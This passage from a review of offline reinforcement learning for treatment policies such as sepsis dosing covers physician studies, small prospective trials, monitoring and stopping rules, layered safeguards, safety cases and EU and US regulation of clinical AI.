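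Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured what doctors do in that position, using a sepsis model other than the AI Clinician. On 6,928 held-out patients, weighted importance sampling put the value of the model's policy 2.97 points above the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 4.61. For patients whose viable treatments varied widely, the estimate was 1.43 points below the clinicians'. The interval for that group ran from −4.21 to 1.83, so the policy may not be worse than the clinicians there, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant. A safety test based on the average would have passed this policy without detecting that drop.

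Then 228 critical care physicians read case descriptions and each decided on treatment for up to six complex patients. Each physician saw one randomly assigned type of advice and decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible decision beforehand.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
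| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three types differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% stands out. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who didn't adopt it often chose a neighbouring plan with slightly more or less fluid or vasopressor, and those plans were frequently good. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case. Poor recommendations still influenced physicians, though. Physicians chose the recommended plan 27% of the time, compared with 8% without advice, and this increase wasn't significantly smaller when the plan was poor.

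An evaluation of the model alone would have underestimated how well the physicians did with it. For another system, it could just as easily overestimate the result, so a hospital has to study the doctors and the software together. The experiment is also limited because it used experts' ratings instead of patient outcomes, and the physicians worked from written cases, with no alarms or other patients waiting.

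### The three prospective trials

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in people.

The first of the three is an insulin trial in Shanghai. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on records of 12,981 hospital patients. For 40 past patients, its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 0.95 for senior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 1.46 for junior ones. Endocrinologists then judged its plans at the bedside of 20 patients.

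In the final trial, the policy guided treatment for 16 patients for five days, and physicians adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. Time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%, while time below it stayed just over 1%. No patient had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

Of the three, this one moved most carefully from records to patients, but its last step had no control group. The patients were admitted to control their blood sugar, which ordinary care would probably have lowered too. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. The training data excluded people with acute illness, so the results provide little evidence about intensive care.

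*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with ordinary stimulation in four patients, whose implants normally send electrical pulses to the brain at a fixed strength. Every two seconds, the policy chose a strength between zero and that fixed level, so it could never exceed the strength clinicians had judged appropriate. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes, and the researchers placed a session of ordinary stimulation between any two sessions of learned control.

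The learned policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy, and most measures of symptoms showed no significant difference from ordinary stimulation. With four patients and short sessions, however, a real loss of benefit could easily fail to reach significance, so Gao and colleagues go too far in taking this result as evidence that the treatment worked equally well. A proper test would set the largest acceptable loss in advance and rule out anything larger.

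Their trial is also the only one of the three to report how off-policy estimates compared with what happened when patients used the policies. For each patient, the researchers trained a model on past sessions, simulated six policies in it and compared the predicted returns with the actual ones from the clinic. The model generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling or a state-weighting method did, and was better at picking the best one, but its average error was about the same. An evaluator like this is more useful for deciding which policy to try next than for certifying that a policy meets a fixed standard.

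The setting was unusually favourable for such a comparison because each patient could serve as their own control and clinical experts supervised every session. Patients with sepsis can't serve as their own controls in this way, because they can't go through the same day twice under different doses.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, tested an app that adjusts exercises and drinking schedules for men with urinary incontinence after prostate surgery. Over three months, the median number of leaks among 16 men fell from seven a day to four. The study had no control group, and 11 of the men had undergone surgery within the previous three months, when many patients are still recovering. The policy's reward measured whether the men kept to the programme, not whether they leaked less. Fan and colleagues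 present the results as exploratory and draw no conclusion about effectiveness.

The three trials treated 36 patients in total. None randomised patients between a learned policy and standard care, and none took place in intensive care.

### What a randomised trial would take

Randomisation prevents confounding, because chance alone decides which patients get care guided by the policy. The difficulty is size. To detect a change in mortality from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

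$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. If 22% of patients die under current care, a trial needs about 2,000 patients in total to detect a fall to 17%. If the relative risk is 0.95, the central estimate from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, it needs about 44,000.

This matters for the OVISS study of when to start vasopressin (*JAMA*, 2025), one of the 45 studies that relied on past records. Its recommendation is simple enough to test without software. Doctors could start vasopressin at the recommended norepinephrine dose in one group and follow their usual practice in the other. But even a large trial might miss a small benefit.

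Very large estimated benefits can be checked with much smaller trials. Yan and colleagues' simulator predicted that their sepsis policy would cut mortality from 6.32% to 1.38%, and a trial with about 470 patients would be enough to detect that drop. Once silent running has shown that the advice is safe enough to offer, anyone who believes the estimate has little reason not to run the trial.

Trials with a comparison group are more practical where mistakes do less harm. REINFORCE, a two-arm trial, used reinforcement learning to personalise messages that encourage patients to take their medication. According to *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, the researchers designed the trial to detect a 10% difference in adherence, but results varied more between patients than they had expected. The same problem would arise in a trial of a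 sepsis policy, where mistakes would do more harm.

### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

Even a successful trial is too small to reveal rare harms, and it can't show how the policy will perform after staff or guidelines change. Before releasing the policy, a hospital therefore needs to decide which harm it will count, how much of that harm is unacceptable, and who can switch the policy off.

Monitoring is statistically easier than off-policy evaluation because the policy in use produces the data, so every importance weight is 1. The betting method behind confidence sequences suits monitoring because staff can check the results after every patient. Suppose 5% of patients have a dangerous fall in blood pressure under the old practice, and the hospital wants to know quickly if the new policy doubles that rate. The hospital starts with a score of 1, doubles it whenever a patient has such a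 fall, and multiplies it by 0.947 whenever a patient doesn't. If the true rate under the new policy is 5% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

If the policy has doubled the rate, the score reaches 20 after about 145 patients at its average rate of growth. By then, about seven more patients have been harmed than under the old practice. If the hospital stops at a score of 5 instead, it needs about 78 patients and the number of extra patients harmed falls to four, but the maximum chance of a false alarm rises to 20%. This seems worthwhile when a false alarm only means returning to the previous treatment for a while.

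No stopping rule detects rarer harms quickly. If the rate of fatal dosing errors doubles from one to two per 1,000 patients, the same method needs about 7,700 patients to reach a score of 20. Fixed dose limits have to prevent such errors, because monitoring will detect them too late.

The 5% in the example comes from past data, so a winter with sicker patients could set off the alarm even if the policy is harmless. One solution is to keep a randomly chosen tenth of patients on the old practice. They provide an up-to-date baseline, and their records preserve coverage of the old treatments for later evaluations.

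### Replacing the policy with a newer one

Each released policy produces records that analysts can use to train and test its successor. Gao and colleagues used the data from each monthly visit to help develop the policies for the next. In the two-dose example, suppose the hospital has 1,000 records from clinicians and then releases an intermediate policy that gives a high dose half the time. After another 1,000 patients, the combined records have an effective sample size of about 650 for the original candidate, compared with about 190 if all 2,000 records had come from clinicians, so moving in small steps gives much better evidence for the next step.

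Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, turn this into an algorithm with a guarantee. Before each new trajectory, it

1. picks the policy with the highest upper confidence limit on its value;
2. uses all past trajectories to compute a lower confidence limit for that policy and for every policy used so far;
3. runs the new policy if the sum of these lower limits is high enough, and otherwise runs the baseline.

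"High enough" means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds after every trajectory $k$:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} J(\pi_l) \ge (1-\alpha)\,k\,J(\pi_b),$$

where $\pi_l$ is the policy used for trajectory $l$ and $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's performance that the user is willing to give up. To estimate a policy's value, the algorithm compares each trajectory's probability under that policy with its average probability under all the policies used so far, and caps the resulting weights. The proof requires the policies to be similar enough for these weights to remain manageable.

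The margins must grow because the guarantee has to hold over any number of checks. For a finite set of policies, the proof's logarithmic term corresponds to giving check $k$ a share $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the failure probability, where $\pi \approx 3.14$. These shares add up to $\delta$ over an endless series of checks. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a Hoeffding bound, the margin at the tenth check is about 1.6 times as wide as for a single check on the same data, and at the hundredth about twice as wide.

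Two features make the method unsuitable for patients as it stands. First, it favours policies whose value is uncertain, because trying them yields information. A hospital would do better to pick the policy with the highest lower limit on its value. Second, the condition applies to the running total. If $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,000 patients have done exactly as well as under the baseline, the condition would still hold if the next 50 all had the worst possible outcome.

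A hospital could instead require each new policy to pass its own test. But if each version may be up to 5% worse than the one before, ten updates could reduce the original performance by 40% without any version failing. Testing each version against the original practice as well as its predecessor prevents this decline.

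## How far several safeguards add up

A hospital could use most of these safeguards together. It could train a policy under a cost limit, test it on held-out records, shield it, run it silently and monitor it after release. How much safer this is than using one good safeguard depends on whether the safeguards protect against the same harm and whether one mistake can defeat several of them at once.

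### When every guarantee has to hold

Suppose the hospital uses a shield like that of Galesloot and colleagues, whose guarantee fails with probability at most 0.1 over the draw of the records, and also tests the average outcome with $\delta = 0.05$. The chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most 0.1 + 0.05, however the two failures are related, so both hold with probability at least 0.85. If the failures were independent, this lower bound would be 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. If the test's guarantee failed only when the shield's did, it would be 0.90.

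Together the two guarantees cover both dangerous actions and poor average performance, but the hospital can be less confident that both hold than that either one does. It can restore the joint confidence to 0.95 by giving each guarantee a failure probability of 0.025, which takes little extra data. In the earlier shielding example, the number of recorded uses an action with no recorded disasters needs before the shield allows it would rise from about 124 to about 141. A Hoeffding test with the same margin would need 23% more records.

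Joint confidence falls further in long arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the first calculation the "sum of doubts". With twenty claims at 95% confidence each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the guaranteed joint confidence is zero. If the claims are independent, it is 36%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports a similar fall toward zero in an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, partly because both treat every claim as another possible failure, even when a claim is there to back up another.

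### When one check backs up another

When safeguards back each other up, their combined miss rate depends on whether they fail independently. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of bad policies together miss only 0.1%. But if a fault in the data defeats every check for 5% of bad policies, and the checks independently miss 10% each of the rest, the combined miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%.

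Adding a fourth check with the same weakness barely helps. Even if it misses only 1% of bad policies when the fault is absent, the combined miss rate stays at 5.0%. A cruder check that misses 30% but is unaffected by the fault would reduce it to 1.5%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, draw the same conclusion about methods for keeping advanced AI safe: a method that fails more often can be more useful if it fails in different circumstances. In their example, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

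Extra checks also reject good policies. If three independent checks each pass 80% of good policies, only 51% of them pass all three.

The backup calculation doesn't apply to the shield and the value test above, because a good average doesn't make up for a shield that allows a fatal dose. If the two guarantees fail independently, multiplying 0.1 by 0.05 gives the chance that both fail, 0.005, not the chance that the policy is unsafe.

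The safeguards are also unlikely to fail independently, because Galesloot and colleagues build the shield and improve the policy from the same dataset. If a dangerous dose happened to do little harm in those records, the shield is more likely to allow it and the learner is more likely to choose it. Such a correlation raises the chance that both guarantees hold from 0.85 toward 0.90, and is harmful only when the hospital relies on one safeguard to catch the other's mistakes.

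### Doubts that more data cannot remove

The failure probabilities so far cover bad luck in the data but not the chance that the assumptions are wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, give an example from nuclear engineering. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the test demands resemble real ones. If they are only 99% sure of that resemblance, and count the test as worthless otherwise, their doubt about the failure rate rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, and more testing can never bring it below 0.01.

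A hospital's doubts about its records are probably larger. If it is 90% sure that the charts contain every important reason for treatment, and $\delta = 0.05$, the chance that the test gives a wrong bound is up to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 14.5%. Even with unlimited records, it would be up to 10%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood propose adding a second argument that rests on different assumptions. They would call two arguments independent if each alone gives 90% confidence in a claim and the two together give 99%, but they doubt this happens often. They cite a study that found physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light were overconfident for more than a century, even though separate groups were checking one another.

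### What the safeguards share

The table lists the main safeguards and what could make each one fail along with the others.

| Layer | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it shares with other layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training under a cost limit | Estimated average harm is within budget | Harm estimates are accurate for the new policy | Records, definitions of state and harm, often the fitted functions |
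| Held-out test | With probability $1-\delta$, the average is no worse than the baseline | Correct treatment probabilities, no hidden causes, similar future patients | The same charts, reward and state, but different patients |
| Shield built from records | With probability $1-\delta$, a sufficiently safe continuation exists after every allowed action | A correct list of unsafe states and possible transitions | Records and state, sometimes the very same patients |
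| Fixed dose limit | No dose above the maximum | The maximum is right for the patient and the software enforces it | Little, if pharmacologists set it without the records |
| Clinician's override | Nothing formal | The clinician notices the error in time | Habits that also shaped the records, but fresh information from the bedside |
| Silent running | Nothing about outcomes | Live data arrive as they will in use | Software and state, but new patients |
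| Randomised trial | A limited chance of a false positive for the average effect | Complete follow-up, and later patients like those in the trial | The outcome measure, if it is also the reward |
| Monitoring after release | A limited chance of a false alarm | Staff record harm promptly and the comparison rate is right | The definition of harm and the live charts |

The safeguards in the first three rows have the most in common, because a fault that affects every chart can defeat all of them. Rhee's stroke policy passed two checks on the same registry before an adjustment for prognosis removed most of its apparent gain. Rhee now proposes six checks, including analyses from outside reinforcement learning. These checks are more varied, but they still use one registry.

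Particle physics has more experience with keeping safeguards separate. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a safety system in the ATLAS detector at CERN that can shut equipment down independently of the system that normally runs it. But separate equipment doesn't help if engineers design all of it from the same mistaken analysis. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium, at a flow well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. Sakharov also points out that safeguards are less likely to fail from a common cause if they measure different things. A hospital could do this by checking doses against the infusion pump's log as well as the chart.

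### Removing one layer at a time

Researchers can find out what a safeguard adds by removing it. Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB with and without a shield, and did the same for DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes. In both cases, the shield helped mainly when data were scarce. SPIBB and DUIPI also protect against scarce data, so the shield partly covers the same weakness.

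*Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that also decide how long to wait before the next command. Without a shield to override unsafe commands, the average wait fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a simulated cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a simulated drone. A measure of how far the system strayed doubled on the cart and tripled on the drone, although the training reward still favoured stability. The experiment removed the override and a related training penalty together, so it can't show which mattered. *Guardian* (2025) has a cleaner comparison between two agents with the same shield, only one of which also has protection for its value updates.

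In *CANDO* (2026), a program learns to correct a robot's movements. A cautious value estimate limits the corrections, and a gate decides whether to carry them out. The average learning score was 69.5 with both, 58.2 without the cautious estimate and 57.5 without the gate. On a peg-insertion task, removing the cautious estimate cut the success rate from 83.1% to 0.1%. Each safeguard did something the other couldn't, but these figures measure performance, not harm.

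*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) reports an observed harm rate of 1.82% over all recorded steps and 1.15% over the steps that passed a risk filter. Nobody acted on the filter, so the lower rate shows only that it can pick out safer situations, and a filter that simply picked out healthier patients would do that too.

None of these experiments starts from a full set of safeguards like the hospital's. Four layers give sixteen combinations, few enough to test in a simulator. To make the test informative, researchers could plant a fault in the records, such as a hidden cause of treatment, and count how often each combination lets a harmful policy through.

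### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim such as "this software is safe enough to advise doctors on vasopressor doses in this unit" and divides it into smaller claims about hazards, data, tests and use. Each smaller claim needs evidence and a list of its assumptions, which makes it easier to spot assumptions that several claims share.

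Festor and colleagues built part of a safety case for the AI Clinician using AMLAS, a method for arguing that machine learning components are safe. They chose four hazards and counted how often clinicians' decisions met the definitions of those hazards across 984,269 recorded decision points.

| Hazardous decision | Times it could have arisen | Share in which clinicians made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
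| Very low blood pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure, maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Adequate blood pressure, signs of fluid overload, maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the number to 18,929. That is only 12% fewer than the clinicians made. Zhao's objection to penalties applies here, because the learner can accept a penalty in exchange for reward elsewhere.

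A strict ban would bring the count to zero, but it would sometimes be wrong. Doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high after some brain haemorrhages, and some patients with untreated low blood pressure were probably receiving end-of-life care. The counts also come from patients treated by clinicians, so they don't measure how often the AI Clinician's own earlier doses would lead to a hazard. Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient", and left out the part of AMLAS that covers testing in use.

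Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning. Among other changes, they have a separate team write a test plan that the developers can't see. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal at least 60% of the time, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide in at most 10% of trips.

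| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers, 1,000 random trips | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Separate team, 500 random trips | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Separate team, mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |
| Separate team, 250 trips starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed Imrie and colleagues' first three tests but failed the last, which examined a situation that random starts rarely produce. The passes were also weaker than they look. With 1,000 trips, a result of 60.2% has a 95% lower bound of about 57.7%, and an average of 15.9 steps doesn't mean that every trip stayed under 20. A hospital could write a similar test for patients whose treatment under the policy would differ most from usual care.

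Zhao proposes a shorter document, an "evidence card", that would list the highest stage of evidence a policy has reached, the share of decisions without reliable support in the records, and the candidates the developers rejected. The rejected candidates would show how much the developers searched before finding a policy that passed.

### What regulators ask for

In the European Union, a learned treatment policy sold as a medical device will have to satisfy both device law and the AI Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the Act's additional duties include conformity assessment, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. The Act also requires risk management and human oversight.

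Most of this is not yet in force for devices. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. Lawmakers moved the dates because the technical standards and assessment bodies weren't ready. The Commission may waive duties that device law already imposes, but manufacturers still face two sets of rules. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry body, had lobbied for a single route through device law, and notes that industrial AI was exempted but medical devices were not.

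In the meantime, the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies. As adopted in 2017, it puts software whose advice could lead to a death in the highest risk class. Manufacturers of devices in that class normally have to run a clinical investigation in people, though it needn't be a randomised trial.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed overseeing such software throughout its life, as Festor and colleagues described in 2022. FDA guidance from December 2024 also lets manufacturers get advance authorisation for planned changes to an AI device, which matters if developers intend to retrain its policy.

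Neither the AI Act nor the device regulation sets a value of $\delta$ or specifies how to combine several guarantees. A company would have to justify those choices itself, and a safety case is a natural place to do so.

### Cautious release or a trial first

Steier comes closest to the view that formal guarantees can justify release. Steier would require developers to check coverage and to withhold the policy until a certificate shows that the possible loss is within tolerance. This rule is demanding by the field's standards, but anyone can check whether a policy met it. In current practice, there is often no such certificate. Waiting for one also keeps the policy from patients who would have done better under it.

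The certificate's weakness is that it depends on every assumption behind the records. Steier states assumptions such as coverage and model structure, and some of them can be tested. But no test on the charts can rule out that unrecorded reasons influenced treatment, so that doubt remains even when a policy passes all the gates.

Zhao argues that retrospective evidence can't replace a prospective study because it can't show how clinicians will respond to the advice, whether alerts will tire them, or what the policy will change on the ward. Alif and colleagues likewise write that benchmark returns in their own field "are not clinical evidence".

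A small calculation supports this side. Suppose that after every test on its records, a hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that the policy helps and a 30% chance that it does nothing and a hidden cause produced the apparent benefit. Another estimator run on the same records would probably pass the policy in both cases, leaving those chances unchanged. A randomised trial with 80% power would find a significant benefit 80% of the time if the policy helps and 2.5% of the time if it does nothing. After a positive trial, the chance that the policy does nothing falls from 30% to 1.3%.

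But requiring a trial doesn't settle when it is acceptable to start one. The first patients need protection too, and at that point the evidence comes from records, simulators and silent running. Fixed dose limits are still needed during and after a trial, because it can miss rare errors. Zhao accepts much of this, and describes the later stages of evidence as depending on the earlier ones without replacing them.

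The disagreement is mostly about what a policy's passing a test on past records permits. Passing seems enough to justify a small, supervised trial if other safeguards limit the damage when the records are misleading. The simplest safeguard is to limit the number of patients. If the policy can affect at most 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, it can't lower the average outcome across all 1,000 by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever is wrong with the records. This limit doesn't protect those 50 patients, so they still need dose limits, a doctor who can overrule the policy and a rule for stopping.

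Routine use needs more evidence and oversight, and how much more depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Zhao would allow a system to learn cautiously during use when it sends low-cost messages to patients, but wants prior evidence and close oversight for drugs and devices. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* makes a similar distinction in intensive care. It accepts software that advises clinicians now, but calls for stronger evidence before software acts unsupervised.
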